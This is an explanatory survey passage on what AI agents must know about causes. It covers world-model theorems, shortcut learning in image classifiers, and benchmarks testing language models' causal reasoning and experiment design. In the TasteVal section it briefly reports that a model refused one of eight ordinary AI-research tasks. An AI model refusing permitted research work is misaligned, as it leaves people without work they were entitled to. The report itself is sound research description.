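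Agents that can pursue many goals may still know little about rare events. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries. For d = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.005, almost five times the probability of the accident. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and behave as if the action never caused accidents. The bound does not fall to 0.001 until the depth n reaches about 2,200. This gap is unfortunate because many of the failures that matter most for safety are rare.

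Versatility also does not imply robustness. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal using only transition probabilities, which usually don't determine whether one part of the current state affects another. If the state includes both lamps, the agent can predict what its own actions will do to the panel without knowing which lamp controls the other. It would need that knowledge if somebody rewired or fixed one of the lamps. Coping with new conditions takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals, so an evaluator who sees a system perform many tasks in one setting cannot conclude that it will cope when the setting changes.

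### Where the model is

"Contain" is a strong word for what the 2025 theorem establishes. Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, and the outsider's algorithm does much of the computation. An engineer who knows the probabilities could write a table of the best opening move for each of the either-or goals in the proof. An observer could then recover the probabilities from the choices of a program that looks up its moves in this table, although the program never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show that an agent uses a model to plan.

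The table trick would not work for an agent that handles every goal, because no computer could store the table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. A real system with this ability would probably need a more compact method, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This is a plausible argument about efficiency, but it is not part of the proof. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out how it stores what it has learned.

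An agent may also know more than its choices reveal. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it would fail the theorem's test. For an agent that passes, the method doesn't require access to the network's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. Richens and colleagues suggest that evaluators could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, but they leave it to future research to develop methods that work at a realistic scale.

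### Weaker assumptions

The 2024 theorem excluded most robots, because their actions change their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended it to such robots, including a factory robot that moves about, handles tools and transforms products.

Both original theorems require good performance under every intervention or on every goal in a set, which is unrealistic. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals, and also allows the agent to choose partly at random. The argument depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of success. Suppose that chance is at most 5% below the best achievable. If the agent is betting on an event with a 90% chance, it can bet the wrong way only about 6% of the time. If the event has a 55%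 chance, it can bet the wrong way more than a quarter of the time. An agent's choices on clear-cut bets are therefore much better evidence of what it has learned than its choices on close calls.

Nayebi also shows the limits of this kind of argument. Even perfect knowledge of what each action would do does not answer counterfactual questions, just as the results of a drug trial do not. No theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions that its test goals never require.

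Cifuentes's version for agents that act at random requires a failure rate below one half, because at one half an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes found simpler test goals that give more accurate estimates at large depths. Each goal is a choice between only two sequences.

The results are odder for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes proved that even an agent to which every state looks the same must encode the transition probabilities, because its goals refer to the true states. The agent needs to know only which outcome is more likely. It can make its opening choice and then act at random until it has completed the required tries, perhaps without being able to tell whether it succeeded. The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, since an agent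 that sees the same thing everywhere can then be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a more modest model, which predicts what the agent will observe. They assume that the environment regularly restarts, so an observer can repeatedly test the agent in nearly the same situation.

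Another unrealistic assumption of the 2024 theorem is that somebody tells the agent how conditions have changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that have to work this out from experience. It proves that if two sets of conditions require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent must reach that state with a different memory under each. The transition probabilities can be recovered from the memory only if it also contains enough information to predict how well the agent would do on a range of additional goals.

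Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, where a corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of each arm. In half of the test conditions, the up and down controls were swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct goal only 19% of the time, although always choosing the same arm would give 50%. Training had pushed it in opposite directions at the fork, and it often hesitated there or turned back. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. They then trained a simple classifier to detect whether the controls were swapped from an agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. On later visits, its accuracy was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without.

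None of these theorems shows that training will produce an agent with low regret. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent for doing well in many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but they add that the agent cannot learn a model that its training data don't determine. Training can also fail when the agent has all the information it needs. In the grid world, Yamin and colleagues told some agents whether the controls were swapped, so they had nothing left to infer. A simple network succeeded every time, but a network with a built-in memory succeeded only 78% of the time, no better than the best network of the same type that had to work out the controls itself.

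## Experiments on what image classifiers rely on

The theorem about robust agents implies that a classifier without the right causal model must fail under some change of conditions, but it does not identify the change. Experimenters look for such changes by altering one thing in a picture, such as the background, and checking whether the classifier still gives the right label. Many of the failures they have found come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when conditions change.

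*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and location all fit those pictures equally well, so test pictures from the same collection cannot show which one a network has learned.

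### Animals in unfamiliar places

The standard example of a shortcut involves a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another cow by the water, the closest label was "mammal". This is probably because most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can lower its loss by treating grass as evidence of a cow.

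Three photographs are too few to show how common the problem is, so Beery and colleagues turned to camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal from 13,553 pictures taken at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine other sites in the region.

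The network mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Adding more training pictures from the same sites hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures to 83.4% with all of them.

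The experiment shows that performance at known sites is a poor guide to performance at new ones, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The gap remained after cropping, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in lighting, camera type or viewing angle may also have mattered, and some of the new sites may have produced pictures that were harder to classify.

### Shape and texture

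*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested more directly what networks use. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet, the collection that Krizhevsky and colleagues used in 2012, classified the same pictures.

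Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise. These results count against the usual account of deep learning, in which later layers recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts.

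Texture is enough to predict most ImageNet labels. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five for 70% of ordinary pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore redrew every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the shapes but left textures that no longer predicted the labels. The small-patch network's score was only 10% when it was trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them from the start classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than one trained on ordinary pictures under most kinds of distortion, including some that were absent from its training, although it did worse on blurred pictures.

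The architecture was the same both times, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data. Changing the data made the network's answers more like people's, but it did not teach the network what a cat is. A network that classifies by shape could still label a cat-shaped cushion a cat.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alterations often change patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes of high-dimensional data or of limited training sets.

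They define a feature as a function f that computes a number from a picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a model for using such features, because its loss depends only on unaltered pictures.

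To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looks like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

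The alterations might have added a faint trace of something visible, such as a cat's ears. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this with a second version, where the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A network that relied on visible features would now give the wrong answer, yet the new network was right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned from the alterations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

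Ilyas and colleagues note, however, that another researcher constructed some adversarial examples that do not use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate kind and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

Non-robust features, like the lamps in the earlier example, are good evidence only while nobody interferes with them. An attacker intervenes by changing these features without changing the animal.

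### Why training favours shortcuts

Sometimes a shortcut contains information that the intended feature lacks. If many photographs are too blurred to show the animal clearly, a classifier can reach its lowest loss only by using the background. But networks also use the background when the animal's shape is sufficient by itself. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains why, using the easiest possible tasks. In these tasks, a simple rule based on shape always gives the correct label, while the background usually, but not always, matches the label.

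The analysis starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Many sets of weights can label every training example correctly. Under certain conditions, gradient descent (the training procedure described earlier) tends towards the smallest weights that get every example right by a margin of at least 1. In real image collections, the weights needed to do this from shape alone get larger as the number of examples increases, probably because larger collections contain more hard cases.

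Using the background can keep the weights small. Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand. A moderate weight on the background takes care of most examples. The weights on shape then only have to handle the exceptions, which are few and so require much smaller weights. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the examples, and code the two backgrounds as +1 and −1. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight v on the background satisfies

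1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.04, v is at least 0.6. If the classifier gets a cow on grass right by a margin of 1, replacing the grass with sand lowers that margin by 2v, which is at least 1.2. The margin is then −0.2 or lower, so the classifier labels the cow a camel. If the exceptions require weights as large as the whole collection does, r = 1 and the upper limit on v is 0, so the classifier does not use the background.

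Shortcuts can also arise without this difference in weights, because training stops after a limited time. At the start, every example has about the same loss and so about the same influence on the weights. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background, the first training step adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the weight on background for every 1 it adds to the weight on shape. Later steps could correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the influence declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that share therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 units to a million.

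The proofs cover only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They started with equal numbers of pictures that fit the shortcut and pictures that went against it, then duplicated the first group until it was ten times as large as the second. The copies added no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

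### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two networks trained in the same way on the same pictures often fail in different ways, so shortcuts do not come only from the data. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

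D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random initial weights. They also took a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection and repeated its last stage of training 30 times in the same way. They tested all the networks on ordinary pictures, distorted pictures, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

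| Mean accuracy (standard deviation, in percentage points) | ResNet-50 | Larger network, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the ordinary test. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict its accuracy on distorted pictures. The larger networks were far more accurate under every shift, but their accuracy also varied, and on pictures with altered contrast it varied more than that of the smaller networks.

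The same problem appeared in systems intended for real use. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease behaved alike on pictures from the four types of camera in their training data, but differed on pictures from a fifth type. The problem also appeared in a hundred versions of a text model. They rated sentence similarity about equally well, but differed in how strongly their gender associations for occupations correlated with US employment statistics, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

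This result is partly encouraging, because a network that behaves better under a shift may be just as accurate on ordinary data. But engineers can't rely on the training procedure to produce such a network. They also can't assume that a retrained network is as safe as the one it replaces, even if the data, code and test score are the same.

### Learning what stays the same

Most of the classic remedies for shortcuts date from around 2020. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds on the fact that shortcuts tend to vary from place to place. For example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country might stand on grass, and 90% in another, while the cows themselves look much the same in both. Engineers usually shuffle all their pictures together, which discards the information about how the places differ.

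Invariant risk minimisation separates the training pictures by place, and each place is called an environment. One part of the network, Φ, turns a picture into features, and the other, w, turns the features into a label. Φ is trained to produce features for which the same w is the best possible in every environment. Grass would not be such a feature, because the best weight on it is higher in the country where it is a more reliable clue.

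This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, training minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the score directly, and w is only a number that multiplies it. The gradient shows whether scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier is not the best one there, and the penalty rises. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

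Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. In the test, colour matched only 10% of the time. An ordinary network was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test, so the method had removed most of the reliance on colour.

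Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, later compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They hid one environment at a time and trained on the rest, giving every method the same number of attempts to find good settings, for a total of 45,900 networks. Disappointingly, ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the best of the other methods. On four of the collections, it beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2 percentage points, though part of this lead probably came from larger networks.

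Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that the best settings for a method depend on the new conditions, from which researchers should have no examples when they choose. Many earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so some may have used the test data. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found that invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training on a different task with coloured digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gave a simple case where the practical version of the method does worse than ordinary training. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that these results do not show that ordinary training is adequate, because it still fails. They suggest that nobody had yet found a substantial improvement on it.

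### Giving more weight to the exceptions

A more successful approach requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a network averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

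Sagawa and colleagues labelled every training picture with its combination of bird and background, and trained the network to minimise the loss on whichever combination was doing worst. This helped less than expected, and in a similar task with hair colour and gender it did not help at all. The networks had so many weights that they fitted every training picture almost perfectly, so no combination had much loss left to reduce. Adding a strong penalty on large weights prevented this near-perfect fit. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background then rose to 84.6%, while average accuracy stayed at 96.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered accuracy on the worst combination to 21.3%.

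Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, instead calculate a weight for each training picture. For a picture with label y and background v, the weight is

u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A cow on grass gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56, and a cow on sand gets 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the animal. But the few pictures with unusual backgrounds now have large weights, so the result depends heavily on which of them are in the data. Makar and colleagues reduce this problem by also penalising the network if its internal features differ between the two backgrounds.

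Both methods use causal knowledge that people supply, namely that moving a bird or a cow does not change what it is. The methods offer little protection against a shortcut that nobody has thought of, such as the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

### Whether a shortcut is a mistake

Some shortcuts are reasonable given what the network was trained on. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons indicated that the network should classify them by shape, and for the coloured digits, colour was the best guide in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, a classifier should rely on the water rather than the bird.

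People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to see subtle colour differences on the walls of a maze, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. On a multiple-choice exam, students who memorise a chapter can score higher than students who understand it. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but losing those surroundings affects people much less than it affects networks.

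These replies explain many shortcuts, but not all. In Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, the shape predicted the label perfectly and the background did not, yet the trained classifiers still used the background. A reasonable inference can also be dangerous, as with the missing traffic cones. People have usually seen cows walk from one place to another, so they know that the background can change while the cow stays the same. A network trained on separate photographs gets no examples of this movement.

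### What carries over to vision-language models

A vision-language model is a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. It differs from the classifiers in these experiments in size, training data and task, so the classifiers' error rates can't be used to estimate its own. A vision-language model from 2026 may reliably recognize a cow on a beach.

D'Amour and colleagues' larger networks, trained on more data, doubled the accuracy on ObjectNet from 26% to 52%, but the differences between equally accurate networks remained. The type of data matters as well as the amount. More pictures from the same camera traps barely helped at new sites, whereas training on redrawn ImageNet pictures changed what ResNet-50 relied on. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, so larger datasets alone would not eliminate shortcuts. Recognition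 in new places is still a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) presents a method for identifying wildlife in different regions and tests it on Beery and colleagues' pictures and others from the Serengeti.

Combining images with text also makes a new shortcut possible. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that could produce a plausible caption without using the picture. A vision-language model might likewise answer a question from its wording and what is usually true. If asked the colour of a banana in a picture, it could say yellow and usually be right. Evaluators can check for this by removing the picture or substituting one where the usual answer is wrong, such as a picture of a blue banana.

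The experiments on classifiers cannot show which shortcuts today's vision-language models use, but their designs can still be used to test any model that can name objects. The test pictures would be ones in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture, or an animal with its background. The original pictures are less useful because they have been public for years and may be in a model's training data.

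## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Language models can learn causal facts from text, so researchers have had to design tests to check whether the models can also work out causes and effects that nobody has written down.

### The dispute of 2023

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT models scored highly on several causal tasks. In one task, a model saw only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and had to decide which affects the other. Zhao, Yan and Hu note in their 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, that the models also did better than earlier methods on counterfactual questions.

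Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in the same year that such models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without being able to infer causes. The altitude question illustrates their point, since the model never sees a measurement but people have often written that the air gets colder higher up. The counterfactual questions were also easy. Zhao and colleagues point out that each typically gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles longer, more complicated situations.

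Models of that period also tended to find causes where there were none. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely record that two events were unrelated. Alibaba's Qwen models often made the opposite mistake and labelled the information insufficient when the text contained enough.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests that a model cannot pass by remembering facts. Each problem in CLadder describes a small causal network and gives the probabilities needed to answer a question at one of Pearl's three levels. For example, a model could be given the death rates from the invented hospital discussed earlier and asked whether intensive care saves lives. Some problems use made-up words for the variables, so the model has to calculate the answer.

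In Corr2Cause, the model is told which variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and nothing else affects any of them. Then, barring coincidences, A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlated. Models from 2023 did little better than chance. Further training on similar questions helped, but performance fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. This suggests that the models had learned the wording rather than the rule. Both tests compare models' answers with computed answers rather than with people's.

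### Repairing a system with a hidden fault

CLadder and Corr2Cause supply all the evidence in the question, but someone investigating a real fault has to decide what evidence to collect. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision with simulated production systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, whose output has dropped. The model can run up to 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair.

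Each system has about 25 controls and 26 signals the model can measure. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause. The others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses does not help the model find the fault.

In each experiment, the model either records 400 units as they are running or sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. It can also run code on the data collected so far. After each step, it sees only the latest result and its own notes, so it has to write down any findings it will need later.

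Chen and colleagues score the repair by running it on the hidden causal model. Write U(a) for the average true output under settings a, ∅ for leaving everything alone, and a* for the best repair that a computer search could find. The share of the possible improvement that a recommendation â achieves is

B(â) = max(0, [U(â) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

The repair works if B is at least 0.9. The fix rate is the share of systems with a working repair. The acceptance rate is lower because it includes only those systems where the model also explains the fault correctly.

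In one of the greenhouses, the plants receive water about 12.1 times a day, but the best frequency is 25.6. This shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Correcting the frequency raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week. On these figures, a repair must gain at least 315 of the possible 350 grams, so finding the right control and turning it up a little is not enough.

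The greenhouse also contains false leads. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with yield, but only because of a hidden difference between groups of plantings. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield at high doses. Testing 25 controls separately would take at least 25 experiments, or 50 to test both raising and lowering each one. Changing several at once takes fewer experiments, but then the model cannot isolate the effect of each.

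To explain the fault, the model must name a signal that marks the hidden cause (here, dead leaf tissue), list the misleading signals, and state whether each lever raises or lowers the true output. To pass, it must average at least 0.8 on these items. Suppose irrigation is the only lever, and temperature and moisture are the only misleading signals. A model that names one of the two misleading signals gets half a point for that item. If the rest of its explanation is right, it averages 0.83 and passes. If it also lists a wrong signal, it gets a third of a point for that item, averages 0.78 and fails.

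### Which faults the models could repair

On 54 systems, the acceptance rate was 43% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 32% for its GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each averaged over three runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights were below 4%. A single run is a rough guide, since GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs on the same systems.

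The fix rates depended heavily on the kind of fault. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 in this table come from a larger set of 540 systems.

| Kind of fault | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes the reported output but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| A filter decides which units appear in the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
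| A hidden common cause makes a harmless variable look guilty | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The best dose lies between two harmful extremes | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

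No model could reliably repair systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of 18 attempts (6%). The models rarely recommended repairs for both causes, perhaps because fixing one already improves the output and makes the search look finished. The subgroup faults also involve a second cause. Three times, Claude Opus 5.5 found exactly the right treatment for each subgroup but left out the other repair.

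The same models can do much better when they are given the question. In a companion test, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, by requesting data from a simulated system. Nine of 17 models reached at least 96% with at least one version of the software that organised their work. Without data, they scored about 50%. The models ranked very differently on the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% to 100% on these questions but repaired almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% depending on the software.

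### Where the investigations went wrong

The simulator can grade any settings a model tries, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a true lever separately in 94% of the systems and tested the levers in the helpful direction in 89%. It tried a working repair in only 50%. In the rest, it usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a lever separately in 59% and in the helpful direction in 44%. Models that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so they nearly always recognised success. Only 55% of these repairs came with a correct explanation.

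Some of the difficulty came from test rules that have little to do with understanding causes. When GPT-6 Astra could see its whole history instead of only its notes, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15.

A comparison with a simple scripted procedure supports the same conclusion. The script records one batch of data and ranks the settings by their correlation with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two most effective settings. It fixed about 51% of the 54 systems, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%. On the 540 systems, it fixed 52.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. Unlike the models, the script kept all its data in memory. In the larger set, it fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or subgroup faults. It also explained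 faults poorly, so its fix rate should not be compared with the models' acceptance rates.

The script tests every candidate by intervening, so its success doesn't mean that correlations are enough. But it has no understanding of greenhouses or causes and still repairs more systems than most of the models, so the models' low fix rates may reflect disorderly searching as much as poor causal reasoning. An engineer who could not rely on knowledge of the equipment might also struggle, but Chen and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows whether 43% is a poor result or a good one. They say that separating poor searching from poor reasoning would take further experiments.

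### When a model chose experiments better than experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with people, and the best model did better than the people. They wrote eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip.

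The human baseline comes from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

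Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours where the best expert needed 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. The average covers seven tasks, since the model refused the eighth. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

This is the same model that repaired barely a third of the systems in the other test, but Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model with experts, whereas Chen and colleagues count how often it reaches at least 90% of the best possible repair. A model could therefore fail most of the repair tasks and still do better than any engineer.

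The research tasks also suit gradual improvement. After each submission, the model receives a validation score that reliably estimates its final score, and any gain counts. The model doesn't have to explain why a change worked. To see how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four tasks and tested two older Claude models. The multiplier of the better one, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop was not statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who lacked it. In the repair test, the models see the reported output, but a partial improvement can lead them to stop before they find a second cause.

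Prior knowledge probably matters most. A model trained on thousands of machine learning papers can make good guesses about what will improve a language model, and can use its experiments to test promising changes. The random roles in the repair test make such knowledge useless. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions, and most either followed a known recipe or combined published techniques. None of these submissions, and none of the experts', contained a component new to the literature.

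The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness matters little when a final score reveals mistakes, but it would matter more to a hospital choosing between treatments.

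### When the data cannot answer the question

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests language models on data analysis and includes causal questions that the data cannot answer, where the right response is to say so. Each task has an invented story about what affects what and a table of data from a matching causal model. The language models can write and run code.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and the soil below lets water through. Soil type also affects erosion directly, but nobody has recorded it. The subsidy works rather like an experiment, because it changes who irrigates. However, farms with impermeable soil never irrigate, so the data don't show what irrigation would do there. An analyst cannot calculate irrigation's average effect on erosion across all farms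 without further assumptions.

All twelve models that Leban and colleagues tested recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging whether the data could answer the question. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be calculated when it could not, usually because of something like the subsidy. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

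GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite right answer, including those it should decline to answer. It passed 96% of these questions on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on a harder exam. This is strong evidence that language models can make at least some such judgements. But every model was overconfident about its numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. The published leaderboards compare models only with each other.

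Designing a study of a real policy is a less well-defined task. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of policies, asked how to measure their effects, and compared the answers with the designs of published studies. On 74 studies published in 2025, the best unaided model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1. It chose the same statistical method as the researchers 49.3% of the time. Always choosing difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy, would have matched the researchers' method in 42 of the 74 studies (57%).

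The published designs provide a human standard, but no people took the test under the same conditions as the models. A model can also lose points for a design that differs from the published one but would work equally well. Shi and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Following a change through to its consequences

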